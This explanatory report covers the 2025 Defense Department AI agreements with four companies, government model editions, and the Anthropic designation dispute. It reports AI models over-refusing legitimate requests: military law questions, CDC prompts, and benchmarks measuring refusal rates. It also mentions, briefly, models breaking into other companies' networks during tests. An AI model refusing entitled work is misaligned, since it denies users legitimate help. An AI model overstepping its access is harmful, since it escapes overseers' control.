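# Government editions of frontier AI models and the 2025 US Defense Department contracts

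## What the contracts and the government editions are

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced agreements with four American AI companies, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, to adapt their most capable models to military and administrative work. Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, which is the most it could pay out and not a sum already committed. The same companies also sell government editions, meaning versions of a model or service with their own training, hosting, safeguards or terms. One of these is Claude Gov, which Anthropic describes as a custom set of models "built exclusively for U.S. national security customers". (The department has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, and many quotations and court papers use that name.)

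The agreements and the government editions began separately. The Defense Department was using Claude Gov by March 2025, four months before the award to Anthropic, and got it through the platforms of Anthropic's business partners, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's suit against the department. The agreements and the editions became connected in early 2026, when the department tried to extend the 2025 agreements to its classified networks.

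### Frontier models and refusals

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The models covered here are large language models, which learn patterns from huge collections of text and use them to generate answers. With access to tools such as a database or a search engine, they can also carry out a task in several steps with little direction from the user. The Defense Department calls such a task an agentic workflow, and its stated purpose for the 2025 awards was to develop these workflows.

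A model refuses when it declines to carry out all or part of a request. In an example from The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), the consumer version of ChatGPT was asked to help rank targets for drone strikes and replied, "I can't provide a prioritization scheme for conducting UAV airstrikes". That is a sensible answer to a member of the public, but the request may be ordinary staff work for a military targeting officer. The law of war permits attacks on enemy fighters and some attacks that will also harm civilians. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models know US military rules, includes a question about a strike likely to cause 15 civilian casualties. The correct answer is that the strike may go ahead only if the expected harm is not excessive relative to the military advantage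 and feasible precautions are taken.

Public models refuse such requests largely because their makers train them without knowing who the user will be. The same words could come from the targeting officer or from someone planning a murder, and it is rarely possible to tell which from the text alone. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, listed preventing "serious harm to users or others" among its goals; OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026. Safety training can also make models refuse harmless requests because of their vocabulary. Johns and colleagues found that two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, refused questions about when troops may fire, apparently because of terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent", although the questions were only about which rule applied.

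Over-refusal, which means refusing a request that the user is entitled to have answered, also happens in civilian work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to arrange access that suited the agency's work. The government's lawyers later repeatedly cited the episode in court, where the judge found no sign that the agency had thought the limits malicious or even careless.

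It is hard to tell from published figures how often public models refuse military requests, because a refusal rate depends on the set of requests tested. In the test by Johns and colleagues, no model refused more than 1.7% of the 519 questions. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, put 221 requests to 31 public models and recorded refusal rates from 25.8% to 98.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, which was in both tests, answered about 94% of the questions from Johns and colleagues correctly but refused about 95% of the requests from FitzGerald and colleagues.

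Most of that gap comes from differences between the two sets of questions. Johns and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions about the rules, and first checked the wording by hand to keep violence out of it. FitzGerald and colleagues, who work for EdgeRunner AI, had US Army veterans write realistic requests of a kind that models were likely to refuse. EdgeRunner builds military models and has a commercial interest in showing that public ones fall short. Neither set is a sample of what soldiers and analysts type at work, so how often models would refuse them in practice is unknown. Both tests predate the strongest public models of late 2026.

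### The three layers that limit a model's use

Teaching a model to refuse is one of several ways a company can limit what customers do with it. The district court described three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude, and the protections on the other companies' products can be grouped the same way.

Training shapes which requests the model answers or declines, and its effects stay with the model wherever it runs. Runtime safeguards are software outside the model that checks requests or answers during use and may record, flag or block them. The usage policy is the set of contractual rules on what a customer may do with the model.

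These limits look different to the user. A written refusal usually comes from the model's training, while a blank reply suggests that a runtime safeguard was triggered. FitzGerald and colleagues got blank replies from Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 12.8% of their requests and presumed that runtime safeguards were the cause. They counted these replies separately because such software is much easier to change or remove than the model's behaviour. They also kept a separate count of deflections, where a model answers in generalities or changes the subject. A breach of the usage policy may produce no visible sign. The district court found that, for Claude Gov, the policy is "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

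A company can loosen its contract terms without loosening the restrictions in its model. In early 2026 OpenAI, like Google and xAI before it, accepted a contract term allowing the department "all lawful uses" of its models on GenAI.mil, the department's portal to commercial AI for unclassified work. Google and xAI also removed some restrictions from the models themselves, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. OpenAI supplied the same ChatGPT that the public uses, with its standard guardrails, so the model could still refuse an officer's request that the contract allowed.

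Where a model runs can also determine whether the company's runtime safeguards operate at all. When OpenAI explained its later agreement for classified networks, it emphasized keeping the model in the cloud, rather than on equipment in the field, so that OpenAI's own safety software would keep working.

### The office and its agreements

The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made the awards using its own purchasing authority. Its task is to speed up the use of data, analytics and AI across the department, "from the boardroom to the battlefield" (CDAO, 2025). The awards added to the language models the office was already supplying by other routes, including an Army workspace open to the combatant commands and the Joint Staff, and the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and planning military action.

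The Defense Department made the 2025 awards through other transaction agreements. The name comes from the statute, which lets the department enter into transactions other than contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. Most ordinary procurement rules do not apply to them. The department often uses them to pay for prototypes, particularly from commercial firms that would find the usual process slow and burdensome. A software prototype may simply be an existing product adapted to a new task and tested on it.

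That flexibility also means the public learns less about the agreements. Poulson, writing about an OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command, refers to their "crumbling public transparency." The Intercept (2026) had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain contract papers for the four 2025 awards, and many of the more than 400 pages it received were heavily redacted. The prices and the names of the companies were public from the first day, but the papers describing the work came out fourteen months later.

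### Networks and security approvals

The department separates its computer networks by how secret their contents are. Unclassified networks carry everyday work, some of it sensitive. Classified networks carry information whose release could damage national security. They have no open connection to the public internet, and only people with a security clearance may use them. Commercial models run on both kinds of network. Vincent (2026) notes in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the suppliers, deployment methods and security levels differ between the two.

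The network can limit a model's usefulness as much as its training does. One US official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, where they could not use GenAI.mil to build agents or connect a model to an inbox. On classified networks, installing a model at all is difficult. Scientific American reported that any replacement for Claude has to clear strict security reviews first, and a specialist told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office inside the Pentagon takes months. The department still moved quickly once it had decided to drop Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, estimated that about 90% of the classified work had gone to other companies' models by 10 September 2026, a little over six months after the break.

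Companies often advertise two kinds of security approval for their government editions. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the government's common security check for cloud services. An authorised service has shown that it meets a fixed list of controls, such as those on access and encryption, and other agencies can reuse that finding. FedRAMP High is the strictest grade. The Defense Department also grades cloud systems by the sensitivity of the data they may hold, using a scale called the Impact Levels. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information, which law or policy keeps from general release, and level 6 covers data classified as Secret. Claude received authorisation at FedRAMP High and at Impact Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025.

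Both approvals certify that a hosting system is secure enough to hold a given kind of data. They don't cover whether the model's answers are right, how often it refuses, or what the customer may do with it. An ordinary public model can run in an approved cloud, so a high Impact Level doesn't show that a model has had special military training. A facility security clearance, by contrast, applies to the company. The department gave Anthropic one at the Top Secret level after 18 months of vetting, which allowed the company to support classified projects.

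### Chronology

- March 2025: The Defense Department begins using Claude Gov.
- 14 July 2025: The CDAO announces the awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- 9 January 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" term into every department contract for AI services.
- 27 February 2026: After Anthropic refuses to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declares the company a supply chain risk, a finding that lets the department exclude a supplier on security grounds. OpenAI signs an agreement for classified networks the same day.
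- 9 March 2026: Anthropic challenges the designation in two federal courts, one for each of the two laws behind it, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records.
- 1 May 2026: The department announces agreements with eight companies for classified systems. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, complains that it has released virtually no details of the terms.
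- 27 August 2026: The district court in California rules the designation unlawful under the law before it.
- 8 September 2026: The Intercept reports on the contract papers, including a clause seeking OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the department say that the clause came from a draft.
- 25 September 2026: A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the designation under the other law by two votes to one, which allows the department to go on removing Claude, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.
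- 13 October 2026: Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged that the court would probably agree.

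## How the four awards were made and amended

OpenAI received the first of the four agreements on 16 June 2025, a month before the other companies. The Defense Department announced it that evening in its daily list of new contracts. According to the notice, now on the Department of War website, OpenAI's public-sector arm would develop prototypes for "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains". The department valued the agreement at $200 million, committed $1,999,998 immediately and expected the work to finish in July 2026.

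Neither side added much detail. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for 'frontier AI' projects*, an OpenAI spokesperson described a pilot to "scope" possible uses, which were "yet to be determined" and could involve any of the company's services. At that stage, the $200 million award was defined more by its subject than by a list of products.

On 14 July the CDAO announced awards to all four companies, which is probably why some later accounts date OpenAI's agreement to July. The Department of War's bulletin for that day, *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), lists only three new awards, to Anthropic, Google Public Sector and AIQ Phase LLC, the San Francisco company that holds xAI's agreement. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms* described the three as joining an effort that OpenAI had already begun.

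The department gave all four companies almost the same deal. The agreement numbers are consecutive, the sums and completion date match, and the July notices use the same description three times, including the same grammatical error ("in across warfighting and enterprise domains"). This fits the CDAO's stated purpose in July of drawing on the companies' "technology and talent". The office seems to have been buying access to four developers and leaving the choice of products for later. DefenseScoop asked whether and how the office had vetted the four companies' models before the awards, and reported that it did not get a fully transparent answer.

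### From prototype to production

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, explains in *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) that the department's contracting officials work out the terms of an other transaction agreement themselves instead of using standard ones. DARPA's *SBIR Sample OT for Prototypes* (2023), a template from one of the department's research agencies, gives an idea of the usual form, though it is for small businesses and the CDAO's text may differ. The template makes the company responsible for a research program leading to a prototype and describes the tasks in a separate attachment, which lets the two sides add work later without rewriting the whole agreement.

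The four awards are "fixed amount" agreements. The parties agree on a price for a piece of work in advance, and the department pays that price rather than reimbursing actual costs.

Section 4022 of title 10 of the US Code, the law behind these agreements, lets the department start a prototype if a nontraditional defense contractor plays a significant part. A nontraditional contractor is, roughly, a firm that has not recently held defense contracts under the government's full cost-accounting rules. If the prototype succeeds, the department may give the same company a production contract without inviting other bids, provided it chose the company competitively in the first place. In the federal spending data, the department recorded all four awards as competed and as having significant nontraditional participation.

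The second condition is commercially important because a company that completes a small prototype can go on to a much larger sale without competing bids. OpenAI told DefenseScoop in June 2025 that its project was "structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement".

The expansion that The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* documents came through amendments, as new versions of the agreements added to what the companies had to deliver. In *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools*, Washington Technology had expected the four companies to compete for task orders under a shared contract, but the department's notices don't mention task orders.

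An amendment of this kind needs the company's consent. OpenAI says it rejected wording the department proposed in early 2026, and that the department removed it. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so it got no follow-up deal for classified networks. Its right to refuse did not protect it from the supply chain risk designation, which rests on separate laws and does not depend on any breach of the 2025 terms.

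Both sides also agreed to share information. According to The Intercept, all four agreements let the department give the companies test datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its "plans and strategies for future AI adoption". In return, the companies comment on the department's AI strategy and brief it on how well their models perform and where the technology is heading. An ordinary software supplier would not expect to see its customer's buying plans, let alone advise on them. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the documents appeared to be the first to spell out the extent of this collaboration.

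### The money and the dates

The department initially committed 1% of the ceiling to OpenAI and the same sum to each of the other three companies, for a total of just under $8 million against combined ceilings of $800 million.

Later commitments should appear in federal spending records. The figures below come from HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes these records. Its entries for the four agreements are *HQ08832590012* (OpenAI), *HQ08832590013* (Google), *HQ08832590014* (Anthropic) and *HQ08832590015* (xAI).

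| Company | Holder of the agreement | Term | Money committed | Entry last changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | 16 June 2025 to 15 June 2027 | $1,999,999 | 31 March 2026 |
| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | 15 July 2025 to 14 July 2027 | $1,999,998 | 15 August 2025 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | 15 July 2025 to 14 July 2027 | $1,999,998 | 15 August 2025 |
| xAI | AIQ Phase LLC | 15 July 2025 to 14 July 2027 | $1,999,998 | 15 August 2025 |

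The recorded commitment to OpenAI therefore grew by one dollar in more than nine months, and the entry has no explanation for the increase. The entry is later than OpenAI's agreement of 27 February 2026 for classified networks, so by the end of March the department had either committed at most one dollar to that work or recorded the money elsewhere. The entries for the other three companies are too old to cover 2026.

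These figures don't show what the companies have earned. HigherGov describes each award as "worth up to" about $2 million because it uses the sum already committed as the potential value. The $200 million ceiling appears only in the department's announcement, copied below that figure. The OpenAI entry lists Las Vegas as the place of work, although its description puts most of the work in the Washington area. Poor data on other transaction agreements is a wider problem, and GAO concluded in September 2025 that better records would help the department judge whether the agreements work.

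Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* contrasted the award with the Pentagon's large IT contracts, which often advertise a huge total, spread it over many years and guarantee only a small part. On the public record, OpenAI's agreement came to resemble those contracts. The department doubled its term and, as far as the data show, left 99% of the ceiling uncommitted. The full $200 million would have been 2% of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that OpenAI then claimed, so the prospect of later government work was probably worth more to the company than the award.

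Published accounts also differ on how long the agreements last. All four notices gave July 2026 as the estimated completion date, but Anthropic announced a two-year agreement, and The Intercept reports that OpenAI's lasts two years. The spending record resolves most of the conflict for OpenAI. Its agreement first ran to 15 June 2026, and the department later extended it to 15 June 2027. By August 2025, a month after the awards, the record already listed two-year terms for the other three agreements. The July 2026 date in their notices may have referred to the first funded stage of the work, but the department has not explained it.

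### The papers released in 2026

Most of what the public knows about the amendments comes from the lawsuit that The Intercept brought with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). The more than 400 pages released include the original paperwork for all four agreements and later amendments to them. They also include one contract for work on classified networks, OpenAI's.

The government left much of the original agreements readable, including the information-sharing terms and the general purpose of the prototypes, but redacted far more of the later versions. The Intercept could see that the later versions added deliverables, but the government had removed the descriptions of them, citing military secrecy and the companies' confidentiality. The documents therefore show more about what the department wanted in July 2025 than about what it was buying by early 2026.

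OpenAI's amendments are the best documented. On 6 February 2026, OpenAI and the government signed a paper agreeing to a version of one amendment, labelled P00003. A further version followed on 27 February and extended the work to classified networks. Under this later version, OpenAI places its own engineers with the military to help staff set up and use the system, if necessary with combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in each region. The government blacked out all of its "System Oversight" section.

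The Intercept found no oversight section in the papers for Google and xAI. This is weak evidence that their agreements lack one, because the government had not yet handed over their contracts for classified networks. The only oversight section in the release is in OpenAI's contract for classified networks, and the other companies' equivalent contracts may well have one too.

Whether the released copy of P00003 is the final version is also disputed. It includes a request for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", wording that OpenAI denies ever agreeing to. The Intercept had requested only final, signed documents, and none of those released is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that this copy was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard the confirmation, and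 days after that wrote that the document "was not the final version".

Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to the under secretary for research and engineering, promised to explain fully how the department had released the wrong document, then stopped answering The Intercept's questions. A department spokesperson later said that the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI. The lawyer promised to provide the correct document but gave no date.

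The signed paper from February shows that OpenAI accepted some version of P00003, though not necessarily this one. A draft could easily have ended up in the wrong file. But the department has answered the question with statements rather than the signed amendment, which would settle it. The 27 February version has the same heading for the models in question, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it.

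### Where each agreement stood in late 2026

OpenAI's agreement was the most clearly active. Its recorded term runs to June 2027, and the department still classed it as a prototype at the end of March 2026, a month after extending it to classified networks. The department therefore moved OpenAI's models towards operational use by amending a prototype agreement, apparently without waiting for a separate production contract. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the February deal "definitely rushed". Early the following week, the company announced in *Our agreement with the Department of War* further wording on surveillance of Americans, so the 27 February document obtained by The Intercept is unlikely to be the latest text.

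Google's original agreement is recorded as running to July 2027, and the company has since reached its own deal for classified networks. According to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*, the language of the classified deal resembles that of the OpenAI and xAI deals. Google has confirmed the contract exists but has not discussed the details.

xAI no longer exists as a separate company. It merged with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, in early 2026, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, and SpaceX took over its Grok models. SpaceX was then among the companies that signed agreements for classified networks on 1 May, according to Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. The spending entry for the 2025 award still names AIQ Phase LLC, but it predates the merger, so it cannot show whether the agreement changed hands.

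Anthropic's position is the least clear. Its agreement is also listed as running to July 2027, but that entry dates from six months before the break with the department. The Intercept describes the collapse of the follow-up deal but does not report a formal end to the original agreement. The September appeals ruling allowed the department to keep removing Claude from its systems, and the department had already moved most of its classified work to other companies' models. Unless the full appeals court reverses that ruling or the department changes its policy, Anthropic is unlikely to use the rest of its $200 million ceiling or win the production contract that could have followed a successful prototype.

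## The warfighting and enterprise work the contracts name

The four agreements name broad fields of work, such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, but very few specific tasks. The companies' own announcements added some detail, mostly about office work and products. The contract documents that The Intercept obtained add more about how company staff and the military would work together than about what the models would do.

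### What "warfighting" and "enterprise" cover

Roughly, "warfighting" means preparing and running military operations, and "enterprise" means running the Defense Department as an organisation, including its hospitals, payroll and contracts. The award notices, beginning with the U.S. Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), don't define either term.

The best guide to the boundary between warfighting and enterprise work is a list the CDAO published in 2024 for a different programme, its AI Rapid Capabilities Cell. According to DefenseScoop, the warfighting uses included planning and commanding operations, intelligence, logistics, cyber operations, uncrewed and autonomous systems, and weapons development and testing. The enterprise uses included finance, personnel, health care information, legal compliance, procurement, supply chains and cybersecurity.

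This list shows that the office was willing to count weapons work as "warfighting", though nothing in the award notices ties the list to the four agreements. The two categories overlap, since both lists include logistics and some form of computer security. A model that tracks spare parts could belong to either category, depending on whether it serves a warehouse in Pennsylvania or a brigade in combat.

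Doug Matty, who headed the CDAO in July 2025, said in the CDAO announcement that commercial AI would help with "Joint mission essential tasks" in the warfighting domain, and also with "intelligence, business, and enterprise information systems". A command's mission essential tasks are the ones it must be able to perform for its assigned missions. Matty listed intelligence separately from warfighting, although the 2024 list had included it under warfighting. The difference probably has little practical effect, because the agreements cover both domains and neither label limits what the department can ask for.

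An unnamed CDAO official described the purpose more directly to DefenseScoop in June 2025, the day after the first award. The official said the department needed talent from companies like OpenAI to build workflows that would "increase Joint Force lethality and enterprise efficiencies". The Joint Force is the armed services acting together, and lethality is the department's usual word for the power to destroy an enemy.

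### How the companies described their awards

OpenAI was the only company to name specific tasks for its award, and the tasks it chose sounded civilian. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the pilot would explore how AI could transform the department's "administrative operations". Its examples were helping service members and their families get health care, making program and purchasing data easier to examine, and supporting "proactive cyber defense".

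OpenAI's announcement left out the warfighting half of the department's description. The next day, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the contract would explore where OpenAI's tools could "improve military operations and cybersecurity" as well as save staff time. Both accounts are consistent with an award that covers two domains, but anyone who read only the announcement would have thought the project was administrative. OpenAI also told reporters that its usage policies at the time barred customers from using its products to develop or use weapons.

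Anthropic's announcement listed planned activities without naming specific uses. The company planned to work with the department to find where AI would help most and then build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data". Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of data, here the department's own. The other three companies did not mention training on the department's data in their announcements. Anthropic also promised to help defense experts anticipate hostile uses of AI, and to exchange technical findings and feedback from operations. The contract papers contain versions of both promises for all four companies, so Anthropic's announcement is the closest of the four to the text of the agreements.

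Google's announcement, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025), was mainly a list of products. Kelly, who runs Google's federal sales, wrote that the department "may deploy" Google's specialised AI chips, Agentspace software and data centres across the mainland United States. Apart from general references to "defense challenges", the only purpose Kelly gave was to spread agentic AI "across enterprise systems". Kelly did not mention any warfighting use.

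xAI (2025) announced its award as part of the launch of a product line, xAI for Government. (Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* quoted a version of the announcement that called the line Grok For Government.) The line included custom models for national security, applications for health care and fundamental science, and help from engineers with security clearances. xAI was offering these to government customers in general, so the list is weak evidence of what its $200 million agreement requires.

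Five months later, xAI's *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025) was more openly military. The company promised models for "classified operational workloads" and said it was bringing AI and real-time insights "directly to the warfighter". It did not name any operation or task the models would help with.

The companies have been much more specific about office work on GenAI.mil. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* lists summarising policy documents, drafting and reviewing contract materials, and producing internal reports and compliance checklists. Google Cloud mentions summarising policy handbooks and drafting emails, and says its work on the portal builds on the 2025 award. These are the clearest public descriptions of the "enterprise" work, although neither company has tied particular portal tasks to payments under the 2025 agreements.

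### What the contract papers add

The Intercept found that all four agreements call for the companies to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". This aim excludes very little, since almost any software that soldiers find useful has some military utility.

A second, slightly narrower passage, also common to all four, describes "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" to deal with problems in areas such as "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Iterative refinement means building a version, trying it on real problems, correcting it and trying again. The three fields are examples, so a prototype for another field would also fit.

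Only one specific intelligence task is publicly linked to an award. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a New York Times explainer, reported in March that the department was using Anthropic's technology to analyse imagery and other intelligence data as part of the $200 million pilot. It treated this as separate from the department's use of Claude through Palantir. The reported use fits the contract's reference to intelligence analysis, but the explainer does not specify what the images showed or what analysts did with the results.

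The Intercept also lists logistics and automated decision-making among the applications, but those are its own words for the prototypes. The contract phrase it quotes about decisions is milder, because software that "enhances" a decision may only give an officer options to choose from, while software that automates the decision replaces the officer's choice.

Much of the readable text concerns services that the companies provide alongside their models. All four promised briefings in both classified and unclassified settings. The companies' engineers and policy experts would join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk or play through an imagined crisis. The companies would also hold "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to predict what dangers the next generation of models might bring. Google's further duties included seminars on responsible AI and briefings on the "AI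 tactics and techniques of adversaries". The Intercept quotes no task specific to Anthropic or xAI.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the forecasting work. Khlaaf told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. In Khlaaf's view, companies have so far offered little evidence in their forecasts and have favoured dangers that suit them, such as an AI arms race. Khlaaf also questioned whether such firms are fit to help design safeguards, citing recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests.

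The contracts' stated reason for the exercises is that the companies can see the next wave of AI coming and can help the department "avoid strategic surprise". That is a fair reason to consult the companies, since outsiders know less about unreleased models, but not to rely on them alone. The department could also pay for independent forecasts, and the published extracts don't make clear whether it does.

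The most specific deliverable is in the disputed copy of OpenAI's amendment P00003 that was released to The Intercept. It required "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". It defined Mission Models as models designed for national security uses with "minimal refusal rates", which OpenAI denies agreeing to.

Even this copy does not describe the problem sets or specify which requests the models should stop refusing. The version of 27 February 2026 keeps the heading about Mission Models, so OpenAI seems to have agreed to test and refine models under that name, whatever definition the final contract gives them.

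The table lists the tasks that the notices, announcements, contract papers and press reports connect with the four awards.

| Task | Company | Document | How specific the wording is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes for warfighting and enterprise | All four | Award notices from the Department of War | Two broad domains, no task |
| Better military decision making | All four | Agreements quoted by The Intercept | A general aim, no type of decision |
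| Intelligence analysis | All four | Agreements quoted by The Intercept | An example of a field, no product |
| Analysis of imagery and intelligence data | Anthropic | Press report, *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* | A real task, without its purpose |
| Cybersecurity | All four | Agreements quoted by The Intercept | An example of a field; OpenAI's announcement narrows it to cyber defense |
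| Autonomous systems | All four | Agreements quoted by The Intercept | An example of a field, with no definition in the quoted text |
| Logistics | Not broken down by company | Summary by The Intercept | One word, not quoted from the contracts |
| Risk forecasting and threat exercises | All four | Agreements quoted by The Intercept | The activity and its purpose |
| Briefings on adversaries' use of AI | Google | Agreement quoted by The Intercept | The activity and its subject |
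| Testing and refining "Mission Models" | OpenAI | Disputed copy of P00003, The Intercept | A defined product for undefined problems |
| Access to health care | OpenAI | Announcement by OpenAI | A purpose, no product |
| Examining program and acquisition data | OpenAI | Announcement by OpenAI | A type of data, no product |
| Prototypes trained on department data | Anthropic | Announcement by Anthropic | A method, no task |
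| Agents across enterprise systems | Google | Announcement by Kelly | Named products, no task |
| Health care, science and national security applications | xAI | Announcement by xAI | Fields in a general product line, not tied to the award |

### The part company engineers play

The four agreements set up something closer to a joint project than to a company delivering a prototype and leaving the military to work out how to use it. For iterative refinement, someone from the company has to learn where the model failed on military problems and change it. The department supports this by sharing test data and briefings on its missions. Anthropic's announcement also described "working directly with the DOD" to choose the problems before building anything.

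In the published extracts, OpenAI's agreement goes furthest because it places company engineers inside the military. They may go to "warfighting support settings", which include the combatant commands, service components and theatre components. A service component is the part of a command that one service provides, such as the Army forces assigned to a region.

The word "support" limits this role somewhat. The quoted clause describes engineers helping government staff use the system, not running operations. In practice the difference may be small, because an engineer at a combatant command who connects the model to a new source of intelligence, or rewrites its instructions, can change what officers see during an operation. It is unclear from the published extracts whether an engineer could make such changes while an operation is under way.

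xAI advertised a similar service to government customers under the name "Forward Deployed Engineering", the software industry's term for placing engineers with the customer. The Intercept quotes a clause on embedded engineers only from OpenAI's papers, but the other companies' unreleased contracts for classified networks may have one too.

### An illustration of an agentic workflow

The department has not published an agentic workflow from these agreements. A CDAO official told Breaking Defense that OpenAI's work would go beyond what the department's language models could already do. The outlet compared the planned agents to virtual assistants that complete mundane tasks.

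It also described an earlier Army logistics project. When the president orders the department to send weapons from its own stocks to another country, someone has to turn the text of the order into entries in the Army's tracking system. The Army used generative AI for this with equipment bound for Ukraine. The agentic version of this task described next is hypothetical, not a system that any of the four companies built.

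1. A logistics officer gives the model a new order and asks for a tracking entry for every item.
2. The model reads the order and lists the items, quantities and delivery dates.
3. It searches the Army's equipment catalogue for each item's stock number. "Artillery shells" could match several types, so it marks the doubtful matches.
4. It queries the inventory database to find out which depots hold the items and how many are fit to ship.
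5. One depot has too few. The model searches other depots, compares shipping times and divides the order between two of them.
6. It drafts the entries and attaches to each one the sentence in the order and the inventory record behind it.
7. The officer corrects and approves the draft, and the software then writes the entries into the tracking system.

An ordinary chatbot could do the second step and much of the sixth if the officer pasted in the right documents. The steps in between make the workflow agentic, because the model uses other software and chooses what to look up next based on what it has just found. Company engineers would probably spend much of their time connecting the model to that software and testing whether it picks the right stock number.

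If the model chooses the wrong type of shell in step 3, the shipment will be wrong even if every later step is correct. In guidance from late 2024, the Marine Corps told staff to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". This is harder when the output depends on dozens of searches that the officer never saw, so step 6 attaches the sources. The approval in step 7 is also a design choice, since an agentic workflow could write the entries without asking.

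Refusals also do more damage here than in a chat. The order might be mostly missiles and ammunition. If the model refused to look up one of them, the shipment would be missing that item, and the officer might not notice unless the model reported it.

Much the same sequence would work in a combat headquarters with different data. Sensor reports could replace the inventory, and a ranked list of places to watch or strike could replace the final entries. The danger of a task therefore depends on what information the model can reach, what happens to its output and who has to approve it, and the phrase "agentic workflow" doesn't indicate any of these.

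### Targeting and autonomous weapons

None of the passages The Intercept has quoted from the papers lists target selection, weapon control or autonomous weapons as work for the models. Its articles reproduce only a small part of what the government handed over. But the reporters would very probably have quoted a readable clause about choosing targets, because it would have been the most striking thing in the release.

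The phrase in the quoted passage that comes nearest to weapons is "autonomous systems", which could include armed drones but could equally mean a driverless supply truck or an aircraft that only takes photographs. The CDAO's 2024 list had separate entries for autonomous systems and weapons development, which suggests that the office distinguished between them. But the quoted passage doesn't exclude weapons.

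General wording can also cover targeting without naming it. Software that helps decide what to strike would "enhance military decision making" in the plain sense of the words. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models for "target identification" in Iran, so the absence of the term from the quoted extracts doesn't mean the models aren't used for targeting.

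The redactions leave the largest gap in what is publicly known about the work. The redacted deliverables could include help with targeting or software for translating documents, and the government's stated reasons for secrecy would apply to either.

Cambridge researcher Sophia Goodfriend told The Intercept that the terms have engineers "working in lockstep" with the department to build systems "for surveillance, targeting, and killing". The published extracts support the claim of close collaboration well. They show shared data, joint exercises and, in OpenAI's case, engineers working inside commands. The claim about what the systems are for goes beyond the quoted wording, but it is a reasonable guess about what a military would want from tools for warfighting and intelligence.

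Goodfriend also sees a conflict between the companies' promises and their contracts. Anthropic and OpenAI publicly insisted on firm limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance long after they signed agreements that mention "autonomous systems". For Goodfriend, this casts doubt on the contractual limits the companies say they want. The promises and contracts conflict only if the phrase includes weapons that act without human control. A company could help plan routes for uncrewed supply vehicles and still refuse to let its model direct a weapon. But the phrase is broad enough to include what the companies later said they would not do, and nothing in the quoted extracts narrows it.

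OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the company's tools support "legitimate national security work", including cyber defense. He said the signed agreement rules out using OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or "high-stakes automated decisions". His reply did not specify which tasks the company is working on. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment on their contracts.

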